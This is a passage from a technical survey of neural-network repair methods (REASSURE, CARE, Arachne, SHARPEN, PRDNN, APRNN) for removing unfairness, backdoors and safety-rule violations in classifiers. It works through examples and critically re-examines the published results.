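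Later layers amplify the early weight's signal a thousandfold, so changing that weight by 0.01 reduces the difference between the scores from 22 to 2. The output weight has to change by 2.1 to complete the repair. Refaeli and Katz prefer the two-layer repair because they expect a smaller change to affect the network's behaviour less, but their own example gives reason to doubt this, since the smaller of the two weight changes has the larger effect.

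3M-DNN divides the network at one or more hidden layers and proposes new values for the neurons there. It then uses the method of Goldberger and colleagues to find the smallest one-layer change for each part, so that together the parts produce the right answer. It keeps trying other values until time runs out, then returns the best repair it has found. This repair always corrects the listed inputs, but a smaller one may exist.

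In practice, changing two layers instead of one barely helped. Across 2,000 single-image repairs of a digit classifier, the average l-infinity change was 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one, and average accuracy was 93.97% and 93.94%, respectively. The one-layer method usually finished within a minute, and the two-layer search took longer. A single trial with three layers, which ran for up to an hour, found a change of 0.251. The one-layer method found a smaller change for every one of the 2,000 images, so the three-layer search had probably missed much smaller repairs.

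### A patch that acts only near the fault

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) keeps the original weights and adds a small second network. Its method, REASSURE, minimizes the change in the output rather than in the weights. The original network is linear in a region containing the faulty input, so adding another linear function there can correct it. A linear program finds the correction whose largest absolute value in the region is as small as possible.

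In their example, the two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the output should lie between 0 and 2. The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

The network breaks the rule only in the region where both neurons are active. In that region, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which ranges from 0 to 3. Adding the patch p(x) = −f(x)/3 reduces every output there by a third, so the new range is 0 to 2. The largest change is 1, at the corner (1, 1), where the output drops from 3 to 2. No repair can have a smaller maximum change, because the output at that corner has to fall by at least 1. The patch printed in the paper, −x₁/2 − x₂/2, breaks the rule at the corner (0.2, 0.4), where it gives an output of −0.3.

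The next step is to switch p off outside the region. REASSURE builds a support network g that equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 within a short distance of its border. The patch is

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K),

where K is at least as large as p ever gets, whether positive or negative. Inside the region, g is 1 and the K terms cancel, which leaves ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), and this equals p. Where g is 0, both expressions in the brackets are zero or negative, so the patch adds nothing. In the narrow strip around the border, the patch fades out. Fu and Li prove that if it fades quickly enough, no neighbouring region that satisfied the property will break it.

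The patch is minimal in that no other ReLU network that satisfies the property and is linear on the region has a smaller maximum difference from the original output. A repair that is not linear within the region could have a smaller maximum difference, and another repair could have a smaller average difference. The repair can also add a very large number of parameters. In a simplified network related to ACAS Xu, with about 3,000 parameters, each patched region added 66 parameters on average. Patching all 87 faulty regions would add about 5,700 parameters, nearly twice as many as the original network had.

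In return, the patched networks kept almost all their accuracy. In the aircraft experiment, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, but to 85.6% when Fu and Li used Sotoudeh and Thakur's method. Fu and Li also removed all 100 watermarks from Goldberger and colleagues' digit classifier, and its accuracy stayed at 96.8%. The watermarks therefore don't protect this network from an attacker who can add neurons. Goldberger and colleagues had concluded that 100 watermarks were enough because removing them all with output-layer changes ruined the network.

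Such a local repair generalizes poorly. Fu and Li corrected 100 misclassified images from the test set of another digit classifier, and its test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the 100 repaired images account for the entire gain, and there is no sign that the repair helped with any other image. Placing the patch at a later layer could make it apply to more inputs with similar features, but it would then no longer be confined to a small region of the input space.

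### How hard it is to find the smallest repair

Wurm asks whether changing at most k parameters of a network can give every input in a given region an acceptable output. If k is zero, this is ordinary verification, which is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method always confirms quickly that none exists. Repair is at least as hard because it includes this case.

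Suppose first that the new weights must come from a finite grid, such as the values that an 8-bit number can take. Wurm proves that the problem then belongs to the class Σ₂ᴾ (Sigma-2-P). Problems in this class ask whether there is a choice that makes some condition hold for every response, where the condition is easy to check once both are known. In a repair, the choice is the new weights and the response is an input that might still break the property. Someone who guessed the right weights would still have to solve a verification problem to confirm them.

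If the weights can be any real numbers, Wurm places the problem in the class ∃∀ℝ, the exists-forall theory of the reals. The question has the same form, but the choices and responses are now real numbers, and the conditions are polynomial because the unknown weights multiply each other. Guessing a solution no longer helps in the same way, because the right weight may be a number like √2, with infinitely many decimals. Searching over real numbers and then rounding the weights therefore switches from one problem to the other.

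Both results are upper limits on the difficulty of repair. Wurm conjectures that repair is as hard as any problem in these two classes. Particular repairs can be much easier. For instance, correcting a finite list of inputs by changing only the output layer takes one linear program if one minimizes the l-infinity norm of the weight change.

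## Finding the responsible neurons and searching for new weights

Methods that compute the smallest change usually work on one layer at a time and become slow as the repair set grows. Other methods do not prove that their change is minimal. They rank neurons or weights by how much they contribute to the fault, then try new values for the highest-ranked ones. They need only a numerical measure of the fault's severity, so one program can repair unfairness, backdoors and safety violations.

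The ranking step, called fault localization, comes from ordinary debugging. *FairFLRep* (2025) describes a program statement as suspicious if many failing tests run it and few passing tests do. Neurons are harder to separate this way because most of them contribute to most predictions. CARE, the method of Sun and colleagues, therefore intervenes on each neuron and measures how the fault changes.

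### Holding a neuron at a fixed value

CARE holds a hidden neuron x at a number β, whatever the input, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. It repeats this for many sampled inputs and averages the bad behaviour y. The result is the neuron's causal attribution:

E[y | do(x = β)]

E stands for the average. "Do" means that the program sets the neuron to β, which is different from picking out the inputs for which the neuron happens to equal β. The definition of y depends on the fault:

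| Fault | What y measures |
|---|---|
| Unfairness | Difference in the favourable answer's score between two people who differ only in the protected attribute |
| Backdoor | Score of the attacker's class |
| Broken safety rule | Score of the desirable answer |

In the ACAS Xu networks the lowest score wins, so a high y is a bad sign in the last row too.

For example, suppose a backdoored network's score for the attacker's class is 1 + 5h, where h is the output of a neuron that only the trigger switches on. On clean pictures, h is 0 and the score is 1. Holding h at 2 raises the score to 11 without the trigger, so the neuron gets a high attribution, which exposes the backdoor.

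For fairness the formula is harder to interpret. Suppose the score for a high income is e + 0.5m, where e depends on education and m is 1 for men and 0 for women. Two people who differ only in gender get scores 0.5 apart. Holding e fixed leaves this difference at 0.5, but holding m fixed gives both people the same m, so the difference falls to zero. The neuron that causes the unfairness, m, therefore has the lower attribution, and a ranking from high to low would pick e instead. Comparing each attribution with the average y when nothing is held fixed would solve the problem. The program may well do this, but the printed formula doesn't, and as printed the measure suits backdoors better than unfairness.

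CARE does this for every hidden neuron, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of neurons. For the income classifier, which has 139 neurons, the analysis used 12,400 samples and took 120 seconds. A few neurons stood out, including the eleventh in the third hidden layer and the third in the fifth. CARE selects the top 10% across all layers, or 13 neurons in this case. In image networks, it considers only the fully connected layers near the output, because the earlier layers mostly extract general features such as edges and textures.

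### Searching with a swarm

CARE then looks for new weights for the selected neurons with particle swarm optimization, a search method modelled on flocks of birds. Each particle is a complete list of candidate weights. In every round, each particle moves according to the rule

v ← 0.8v + r₁(p − w) + r₂(s − w)

w ← w + v

where w is the particle's position, v its velocity, p the best position it has found so far and s the best position that any particle has found. The numbers r₁ and r₂ are drawn at random between 0 and 0.41. Take a single weight of 0.5 with a velocity of 0.1, and suppose that p is 0.7, s is 1.0, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.3. The new velocity is 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.27, and the weight moves to 0.77.

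CARE uses 20 particles and runs for at most 100 rounds, stopping early after 10 consecutive rounds without improvement. According to the paper, every particle starts at the original weights with zero velocity. If that were literally true, w, p and s would all be equal and no particle would ever move, so the program must spread the particles out in some way.

The best position is the one with the lowest value of

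fitness = (1 − a) · violation + a · (1 − accuracy).

The violation is the attack success rate for backdoors, the violation rate for safety rules, and, for fairness, the share of sampled pairs who differ only in the protected attribute but get different decisions. The parameter a, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy counts relative to violation. At a = 0.8, one percentage point of accuracy counts as much as four points of violation, while at a = 0.1, one point of violation counts as much as nine points of accuracy. The formula has no term for the size of the weight change, so the repair is small only in the sense that 90% of the neurons keep their weights.

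For the income classifier, Sun and colleagues set a to 0.8. The search stopped after 17 rounds, the last 10 without improvement. The gap between women and men fell from 1.30 to 0.70 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. The repair took four minutes, half of it spent ranking the neurons.

The gap of 0.70 points is for an artificial population. Sun and colleagues sampled every input feature independently, so gender in their sample is unrelated to occupation or working hours. With independent features, the gap between the groups cannot exceed the share of pairs who get different decisions, so a search that reduces that share also tends to reduce the gap. In real census data the features are related, and this limit no longer holds.

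### Results on nine networks

Sun and colleagues repaired three networks for each kind of fault. The fairness networks predict income, creditworthiness and whether a bank customer will take up a savings offer. For the aircraft networks, the table gives the share of 10,000 known counterexamples on which the network still violates the rule.

| Network and fault | Fault before | Fault after | Accuracy |
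|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gap by race | 4.31 points | 1.19 points | 88% to 85% |
| Income, gap by age | 3.31 points | 2.30 points | 88% to 86% |
| Income, gap by gender | 1.30 points | 0.70 points | 88% to 86% |
| Credit, gap by age | 6.59 points | 0.05 points | 100% to 100% |
| Credit, gap by gender | 5.24 points | 3.74 points | 100% to 100% |
| Bank, gap by age | 5.44 points | 0.28 points | 92% to 91% |
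| Traffic signs, backdoor | 98.1% | 0% | 96.6% to 96.5% |
| Handwritten digits, backdoor | 98.7% | 0% | 99.1% to 98.7% |
| Clothing, backdoor | 99.8% | 0.07% | 91.4% to 92.0% |
| ACAS Xu, "weak left" rule | 100% | 0.65% | – |
| ACAS Xu, "clear of conflict" never worst | 100% | 0% | – |
| ACAS Xu, no strong turns | 100% | 0.01% | – |

Sun and colleagues count all of these repairs as successful. They had set a limit of one percentage point for the fairness gap, but three of the six fairness repairs leave a larger gap. All six gaps are below 5 points, which they consider a more realistic limit. On average, the gap shrank by 62%.

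The backdoor results look much stronger, but they are only indirect evidence about whether the attacker's own trigger still works. Sun and colleagues assumed that the repairer doesn't know the trigger, so they reconstructed it from the network with an existing technique. They then measured the attack success rate with the reconstructed trigger, which doesn't look exactly like the original. A rate of zero therefore shows that the reconstructed trigger no longer works.

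In the aircraft networks, none of 10,000 inputs that the network had handled correctly went wrong after the repair. However, 35 of 36 networks had an acceptable reason for breaking the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst advisory, so the repair for that rule removed behaviour that was not really a fault. Sun and colleagues also ran the linear-programming method of Sotoudeh and Thakur on the three networks. It removed 97.4% of the violations, compared with CARE's 99.6%, but it gives a proof for its repair set.

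The choice of a mattered most for fairness repairs. In the bank network, raising a from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the remaining gap from 0.1 to 3.68 points. Accuracy also rose with a, and above a = 0.7 it was higher than before the repair. In the income classifier, setting a to 0.2 lowered accuracy by five points. Backdoor repairs lowered accuracy by less than one point whatever the value of a, since removing a backdoor does not conflict with classifying clean pictures correctly. Sun and colleagues chose a separately for each task, from 0.1 for the race gap to 0.8 for the gender gap. They based these choices on experiments with the same networks, so someone repairing a new network should expect to try several values before getting results this good.

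### Does it matter which neurons one picks?

To test the ranking, Sun and colleagues ran the same search on three other selections. One consisted of the neurons with the largest gradients, meaning those where a slight change in the neuron's value changes the output most. Another was an equally large random selection, and the last was the whole network. Averaging their tabulated results gives the following, with the percentage points of accuracy lost in brackets:

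| Fault | CARE's ranking | Gradient | Random | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness removed | 61.9% (1.5) | 73.6% (17.8) | 73.7% (11.8) | 67.8% (20.1) |
| Backdoor success removed | 99.5% (−0.1) | 27.4% (0.2) | 6.4% (2.3) | 36.2% (0.4) |
| Safety violations removed | 99.8% (0) | 35.7% (0) | 24.4% (0) | 74.2% (0) |

Some of these averages differ from those in the paper's text, which gives an accuracy loss of 8.9 points with random neurons in the fairness tasks and 55.6% for safety repair with all neurons. Sun and colleagues corrected a programming error in one of the safety experiments, and the text may still contain some old figures.

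How neurons are ranked matters a great deal for removing backdoors. Repairing randomly chosen neurons barely helped. Accuracy hardly changed under any selection method, except in one case with random neurons, so CARE's advantage doesn't come from losing more accuracy. CARE also did clearly better on the safety tasks, although choosing neurons by gradient worked nearly as well on one of the three networks, where it removed 92.5% of the violations.

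Sun and colleagues gave the search over all neurons only as much time as CARE's search had taken, and it had not converged when the time ran out. The result shows that a smaller search is faster, which is a practical reason for localization, but not that a longer search over the whole network would fail.

CARE removed less unfairness than random selection did. Repairing random neurons removed 99.5% of the race gap but lowered accuracy by 14 points, while repairing CARE's neurons removed 72.2% and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. CARE normally returns an error if accuracy falls by more than three points, so its own repair of the race gap is borderline. The same rule would have rejected 17 of the 18 fairness repairs in the other three columns. The exception is the bank network with gradient selection, where the repair removed 93% of the gap and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, almost as good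 as CARE's 95% and 1.3 points.

### Fairer, or just more uniform?

A network that gives everyone the same answer has no fairness gap, which could explain how random neurons beat CARE on fairness. Sun and colleagues do not report how often each repaired network gave a favourable decision, but accuracy can be used as a rough test. If a network always gives the more common answer, its accuracy equals that answer's share of the data. In the full datasets, about 76% of people earn $50,000 or less, 70% of the credit applicants are good risks and 88% of the bank customers decline the offer.

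| Task | Always the common answer | CARE | Gradient | Random | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 76% | 85% | 76% | 74% | 75% |
| Income, age | 76% | 86% | 70% | 78% | 74% |
| Income, gender | 76% | 86% | 74% | 77% | 78% |
| Credit, age | 70% | 100% | 60% | 88% | 65% |
| Credit, gender | 70% | 100% | 80% | 81% | 58% |
| Bank, age | 88% | 91% | 90% | 88% | 86% |

The income results by race fit the suspicion well. All three alternatives ended up within two points of 76% accuracy, with a gap of at most 0.02 percentage points, as one would expect if the networks had come to predict a low income for almost everyone. This is an inference, because a network can also reach 75% accuracy by making many different mistakes.

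The fitness formula, in which lower is better, even encourages this outcome. For the race gap, a was 0.1. A network that predicts a low income for everyone has no violations and an error rate of 24%, so its fitness is 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024. CARE's repaired network has an error rate of 15%, which contributes 0.015 to its fitness. If more than 1% of the sampled pairs still get different decisions, it ranks below the constant network. At a = 0.8, the constant network would score 0.192 and rank below almost any reasonable classifier.

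A constant answer does not explain the credit results. The three repaired networks were 58%, 60% and 65% accurate, which is below what the constant answer would achieve, and the repairs removed only 3% to 14% of the unfairness, so the search just damaged these networks. With random neurons, the bank network matched the constant answer's accuracy but kept a third of its gap, so it was not giving everyone the same answer either. Counting the favourable decisions before and after each repair would show whether any network had started giving everyone the same answer. Later re-tests of CARE on fairness also make its advantage there look less certain.

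### Arachne, the earlier search method

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced the combination of localization and swarm search that CARE later used. Its program, Arachne, adjusts individual weights in the last layer. Arachne gives each weight two scores. The gradient loss is how strongly the network's error responds to a change in the weight, and the forward impact is the weight multiplied by the value of the neuron that feeds it. Arachne keeps every weight for which no other weight scores higher on both. It does not add the scores, because a weight can have a large impact without being responsible for the error. If three weights score (5, 1), (3, 3) and (2, 2), it keeps the first two and drops the third, because (3, 3) is higher on both scores.

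Sohn and colleagues tried to correct one misclassified picture at a time, in networks that they had deliberately undertrained. The table shows how many of 30 attempts succeeded without breaking any of 200 correct pictures:

| Selection | Traffic signs | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 63% | 37% |
| Gradient loss only | 27% | 20% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

They conclude that localization is necessary. But the comparison favours their method, because the two alternatives got only as many weights as there were faulty pictures, which means one. With five faulty pictures, Arachne selected about five weights on average. A single random weight in the last layer may well have no influence on the two classes, so its failure is weak evidence of what five or ten random weights could do.

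In another experiment, Arachne repaired an object classifier whose most common mistake was labelling cats as dogs. The repair reduced these mistakes by 27.5% on the training pictures and 21.3% on the test pictures, but the network then labelled more dogs as cats than before. Overall accuracy barely changed. The repair had mainly shifted the border between the two classes, which is useful if one kind of mistake is more dangerous than the other.

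In the revised version of *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), the program can also select weights from earlier layers. It divides each weight's scores on inputs the network gets wrong by its scores on inputs the network gets right, so a weight that matters equally for both is less likely to be selected. Differential evolution replaces the swarm. It builds a new candidate by adding the difference between two existing candidates to a third, and keeps it if it is at least as good as the candidate it would replace. The repairs also fixed 61.3% of unseen mistakes of the same kind, compared with 10.2% for an earlier method that relies on further training. In a classifier that was worse at recognizing women's faces than men's, Arachne raised the accuracy for women from 86.8% to 88.8%.

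Several later methods keep Arachne's two scores or its general plan. FairFLRep applies the scores to unfairness and again changes only the last layer. *RepTran* (2026) combines the two scores with a score for whole neurons to select weights in the feed-forward parts of transformers. NeuRecover, described in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), uses the training history instead. It finds inputs that the network used to get right and later got wrong, as well as inputs that improved, and selects weights that affect only the first group. This requires saved copies of the network from different stages of training, which someone who bought the finished network won't have. The simpler NeuRecoverLite looks for weights that affect failed inputs but not passed ones, then repairs them with a particle swarm.

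### Comparing a faulty network with a clean one

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* introduced SHARPEN in April 2026. SHARPEN ranks neurons by their Shapley values, which divide a joint result among its contributors. Suppose an output is 0 without neurons A and B, 2 with A alone, 4 with B alone and 10 with both. A contributes 2 if it is added first and 6 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. B contributes 4 or 8, so its value is 6, and the two values sum to the full output of 10. With many neurons there are too many orders to try, so SHARPEN uses an approximation that needs only one backward pass.

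To find a backdoor, SHARPEN calculates these values for two networks, the faulty one and a clean version from before the attack. It ranks the layers by their average difference, then ranks the neurons within the top-ranked layers by theirs. In one backdoored image classifier, the last two fully connected layers had the largest differences, followed by some of the later convolutional layers.

This ranking requires a clean network, which limits its usefulness. Someone who still has the clean network could use it instead of repairing the faulty one. The buyer of a backdoored network has no clean version and so cannot compute the ranking. CARE needs no clean network, so comparisons between the two methods on backdoors give SHARPEN an advantage it would often lack in practice.

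SHARPEN searches for new weights with CMA-ES, which samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the better ones. This lets the search account for weights that should change together. SHARPEN's objective combines the violation, the loss of accuracy, the distance between the neurons' values on faulty and clean inputs, and the squared size of the weight change. Unlike CARE, SHARPEN penalizes large weight changes directly, but the coefficient on this penalty is only 0.001 in the backdoor experiments, compared with 20 for the loss of accuracy.

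The experiments used three kinds of trigger on each of three image networks. These are the averages over the three triggers:

| Network | CARE: change in attack success | CARE: change in accuracy | SHARPEN: change in attack success | SHARPEN: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, everyday objects | −97.9% | −5.8% | −98.7% | −1.0% |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | −94.4% | −4.3% | −100.0% | +4.7% |
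| VGG16, larger photographs | −0.8% | −2.2% | −91.9% | −5.3% |

On VGG16, CARE ran for about 11 hours, spent more than nine of them ranking the neurons, and did not remove the backdoor. SHARPEN took three minutes. CARE's method of holding one neuron fixed at a time is evidently too slow for networks of this size. However, SHARPEN's repair reduced VGG16's accuracy by 11.3% for one of the triggers. The published table contains at least one error, since its figure for another method, INNER, would put the network's accuracy above 100%.

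In the fairness tasks, SHARPEN reduced unfairness by 78% on average and accuracy by 1.8%. Applying a different search method to the same neurons reduced unfairness by 87% and accuracy by 3.0%.

SHARPEN's test of its ranking agrees with the pattern in CARE's results. On a backdoored VGG13, changing the highest-ranked neurons cut the attack success rate by 99%, while changing random neurons cut it by 0.5% and changing the lowest-ranked ones by 0.05%. For unfairness by race in the income data, the corresponding reductions were 91%, 36% and 17%. Choosing the highest-ranked neurons worked best in both tasks, but changing random neurons had a sizable effect only in the fairness task. This is probably because a gap between groups depends on many borderline decisions, which a change almost anywhere in the network can shift. To stop a backdoor, the change has to affect the particular neurons that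 carry the trigger's signal.

### A cause, or a good place to intervene?

Sun and colleagues say that their method finds the neurons that cause the defect, whereas gradients show only a statistical correlation. Holding a neuron at a fixed value is an intervention, so it reveals that neuron's effect on the defect. But a neuron can have such an effect without being where the defect began. Suppose a trigger switches on neuron A, which switches on neuron B, which raises the score of the attacker's class. Changing either neuron can stop the attack, so ranking neurons by their effect would not necessarily place A above B.

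A successful repair can be misleading evidence of location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they garbled its subject in the prompt, restored the internal values of a few neighbouring layers, and measured how far the right answer recovered. They then overwrote the fact by editing one layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the localization result raised this only to 94.8%. At the layer that the editing method normally uses, edits worked slightly worse for facts that appeared to be stored there.

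Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. With a simple editing method, editing heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked much better than editing random ones. But when they optimized the edits, editing random heads often worked just as well. They also tried editing single heads chosen at random, and for five of the 24 they tried, editing that head alone was as effective as adjusting the whole model.

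This suggests that the neurons CARE selects may just be the ones where a weak search succeeds easily. Its search is fairly weak, with 20 particles and at most 100 rounds. Testing this explanation would require a much stronger search on random neurons. SHARPEN's experiment comes close, because its more sophisticated search also failed to remove a backdoor by changing random neurons. In that network, location seems to matter when only a few neurons can be changed, though it may matter less when more can be. Whether a single neuron has only one role is a separate dispute.

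The revised version of Arachne includes a more direct test of whether a method finds causes. Sohn and colleagues changed one randomly chosen weight until at least 0.1% of the test predictions changed, then checked how highly their method ranked that weight. The fault's true location is known in this test, but ordinary faults come from training and may have no single location.

Someone who only wants to remove a fault needs a good place to intervene and doesn't have to find where the fault originates. The origin matters if others will reuse parts of the network. Suppose a repair cancels a backdoor's signal in the last layers. If a later user replaces those layers to adapt the network to a new task, the signal from the earlier layers will still be there. Gu and colleagues' backdoor survived retraining for Swedish signs in this way.

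### No proof for inputs outside the sample

These searches prove nothing about inputs they did not sample. A fitness of zero would mean only that the sample contains no failures. After one of CARE's aircraft repairs, all 10,000 former counterexamples satisfied the rule. If the rule still failed for 0.03% of such inputs, a sample of that size would contain no failures about 5% of the time. Even at that rate, the input box could contain infinitely many failures.

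One could combine the search with a complete verifier, in the kind of loop that Goldberger and colleagues used. For the network that broke the "weak left" rule, sampling is enough to show that the repair is incomplete, because about 65 of the 10,000 sampled inputs still break the rule.

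## Computing the smallest change that corrects a list of inputs

If the faulty inputs form a finite list, one can calculate a repair instead of searching for it. This is difficult because changing the weights of a ReLU network can switch neurons on or off as well as alter the values they pass on, so the output does not change linearly with the weights. Trying every on/off combination is infeasible, since 100 neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

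### One copy for switching and one for values

Sotoudeh and Thakur get around this by separating the two effects of a weight. Their program, PRDNN, makes two copies of the network. The activation channel keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on, while the value channel computes the output. A neuron in the value channel passes its value along, even a negative one, if its counterpart in the activation channel is on, and outputs zero otherwise. Before the repair both copies have the same weights, so together they compute the same function as the original network.

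PRDNN then changes the weights in one layer of the value channel. The activation channel stays as it was, so for any given input the same neurons remain on. The layers before the edited one deliver fixed numbers to it, and the layers after it multiply its results by fixed weights and add them up. Each unknown weight change is therefore multiplied only by known numbers, and the new output is

N′(x) = N(x) + JΔ.

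Δ is the list of weight changes. J, the Jacobian, is a table with one row for each output and one column for each weight. Each entry is the change in that output per unit of change in that weight. Software for training networks can compute J automatically. In an ordinary network, the product JΔ approximates the change in the outputs when the weight changes are small. In the two-channel network, it is exact for changes of any size, but only if they are confined to one layer, because changing two layers would multiply unknown weights by each other.

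The method also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh. For these, the value neuron replaces the curve with its tangent at the point given by the neuron's twin. The tangent is a straight line, so the output is still linear in the weight changes.

### A repair worked out by hand

The Sotoudeh and Thakur example has one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(−x), h₂ = ReLU(x), h₃ = ReLU(x − 1), N(x) = −h₁ − h₂ + h₃.

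The network N outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair should move the first output to between −1 and −0.8, and the second to between −0.2 and 0. PRDNN may change four numbers in the first layer. Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the changes to the weights from x to the three neurons, and Δ₄ is the change to the constant in h₃.

At x = 0.5 only h₂ is on, and its value becomes 0.5(1 + Δ₂), so

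N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂.

At x = 1.5 both h₂ and h₃ are on, so

N′(1.5) = −1.5(1 + Δ₂) + 1.5(1 + Δ₃) − 1 + Δ₄ = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

Putting these outputs into the required ranges and rearranging gives

0.6 ≤ Δ₂ ≤ 1

0.8 + 1.5Δ₂ ≤ 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 1 + 1.5Δ₂.

These inequalities are linear, as a linear program requires, but the quantity to minimize must be linear too. The l1 norm is not linear because it contains absolute values. The usual solution adds a variable tᵢ for each change Δᵢ, requires −tᵢ ≤ Δᵢ ≤ tᵢ, and minimizes the sum of the tᵢ. For the l-infinity norm, it is enough to minimize a single t that bounds every change.

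This program is small enough to solve by hand. Δ₁ appears in neither constraint, so it stays at zero. Δ₂ must be at least 0.6, and raising it further only makes the other constraint harder to meet, so it is 0.6. That leaves 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≥ 1.7. Δ₃ contributes more per unit than Δ₄, so the l1 norm is smallest when Δ₃ alone changes, by 1.7/1.5 = 1.133. The l1 norm of the repair is then 1.733. Minimizing the l-infinity norm instead gives Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ = Δ₄ = 0.68, which reduces the largest single change from 1.133 to 0.68 but raises the l1 norm to 1.96.

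The new outputs under the l1 repair are −0.8 and −0.2, both at the edge of their permitted ranges. This is typical of a smallest repair, which changes the weights only as much as needed to meet the requirements. Anyone who wants a safety margin has to include it in the inequalities.

### What the proof covers

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that a solution to the linear program gives the smallest change to the chosen layer of the value channel that makes the network meet every requirement on the list. They also prove that if the program has no solution, no change to that layer can meet all the requirements. The time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

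Neither result holds for an ordinary network. Applying the changes of 0.6 and 1.133 to the ordinary version of the example gives an output of −0.733 at x = 0.5, which is too high. With the larger weight, h₃ becomes active at about x = 0.47 instead of x = 1, so it now affects the output at x = 0.5. The smallest l1 change to the first layer of the ordinary network is 0.6 for Δ₂, 1.2 for Δ₃ and −0.1 for Δ₄, a total size of 1.9.

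An ordinary network can also be repairable when the two-channel one is not. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network whose output is 0.5 for every input above 2. Suppose a repair must make the output at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. All three inputs are in the same linear region, and PRDNN cannot move the region's borders, so the repaired output must be a straight line across them. That line must rise by at least 0.1 between 2.5 and 3, which puts it at 0.6 or more at 3.5, above the limit of 0.5, so PRDNN fails. Changing the weights of an ordinary network can place a border between the inputs, which lets the line bend there. When PRDNN proves that a layer has no repair, it is therefore sensible to try another layer or another method.

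The distinction disappears for a last layer with no activation function after it, where the ordinary network needs no second channel.

### Repairing SqueezeNet on difficult photographs

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested PRDNN on a version of SqueezeNet that distinguishes nine classes. The network was 93.6% accurate on ordinary photographs of these classes but only 18.6% accurate on 752 photographs from a collection of images that modern classifiers commonly misclassify. They used 100, 200, 400 or all 752 of these photographs as the repair set. For each photograph, the correct class must score at least as high as each of the other eight, so the full set produces 6,016 inequalities.

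PRDNN repaired each of the network's ten editable layers separately. They then measured drawdown on about 500 ordinary photographs and compared the results with fine-tuning of the whole network at two settings:

| Photographs in the repair set | PRDNN, best layer | PRDNN, worst layer | Fine-tuning, two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 39.0 points | 10.2 and 8.2 points |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
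| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 13.8 and 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 15.4 and 13.4 |

Both methods corrected every photograph in the repair set, so PRDNN's advantage was its lower drawdown. That advantage depended heavily on which layer was repaired, and even the smallest possible change to a badly chosen layer did several times as much damage as fine-tuning. Repairs to later layers generally did less harm, which gives a rule of thumb for networks of this type. But Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best layer using the same photographs on which they report its drawdown, so the best-layer figures somewhat understate the drawdown. There were only about 500 of these photographs, so each percentage point represents about five of them.

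For the full set, PRDNN repaired seven of the ten layers, proved that two others had no repair, and ran out of time on the remaining one. Fine-tuning cannot provide such a proof, because a failed attempt may only mean that the settings were wrong.

Repairing the best layer for all 752 photographs took eight and a half minutes, while fine-tuning took 82 and 153 minutes. Someone who doesn't know the best layer in advance has to try them all, which took just over four hours in sequence or 86 minutes in parallel. Much of this time went into computing Jacobians one after another, because the software had no efficient method for computing them.

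Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried fine-tuning only one layer and stopping early. This caused almost no drawdown, but the resulting network was right on at most 28% of the repair set. They did not measure generalization because the photographs share no feature that a repair could capture.

### Keeping the original architecture

A simple implementation of the two-channel network doubles the size of the network, though a better one could store only the original weights and the one edited layer. Tao and colleagues found that processing 10,000 handwritten digits took 0.2 seconds before the repair and 0.35 seconds after it. The repaired network is also no longer a standard network, so a verifier written for standard networks may need to be adapted.

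Repairing a two-channel network can also introduce jumps in its output, which an ordinary ReLU network never has. In the worked example, the repaired output approaches −1.6 as x rises towards 1, but is about −0.47 just above 1. The original output was close to −1 on both sides. Neither of the two listed inputs is near 1, so no constraint in the linear program prevents the jump.

APRNN, a program by Tao and colleagues, edits the network without changing its architecture. It requires each neuron to stay in a chosen state for each listed input. A neuron that receives wx + b must satisfy wx + b ≥ 0 to be on and wx + b < 0 to be off. For a given x, these are linear inequalities in the unknown weight w and constant b. As long as they hold, the output is also linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can find the repair.

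APRNN changes the weights of one layer and can also change the constants in all later layers. The repair remains a linear program because the network multiplies those constants only by known weights. The program minimizes a combination of the changes in the parameters and in the outputs for the listed inputs.

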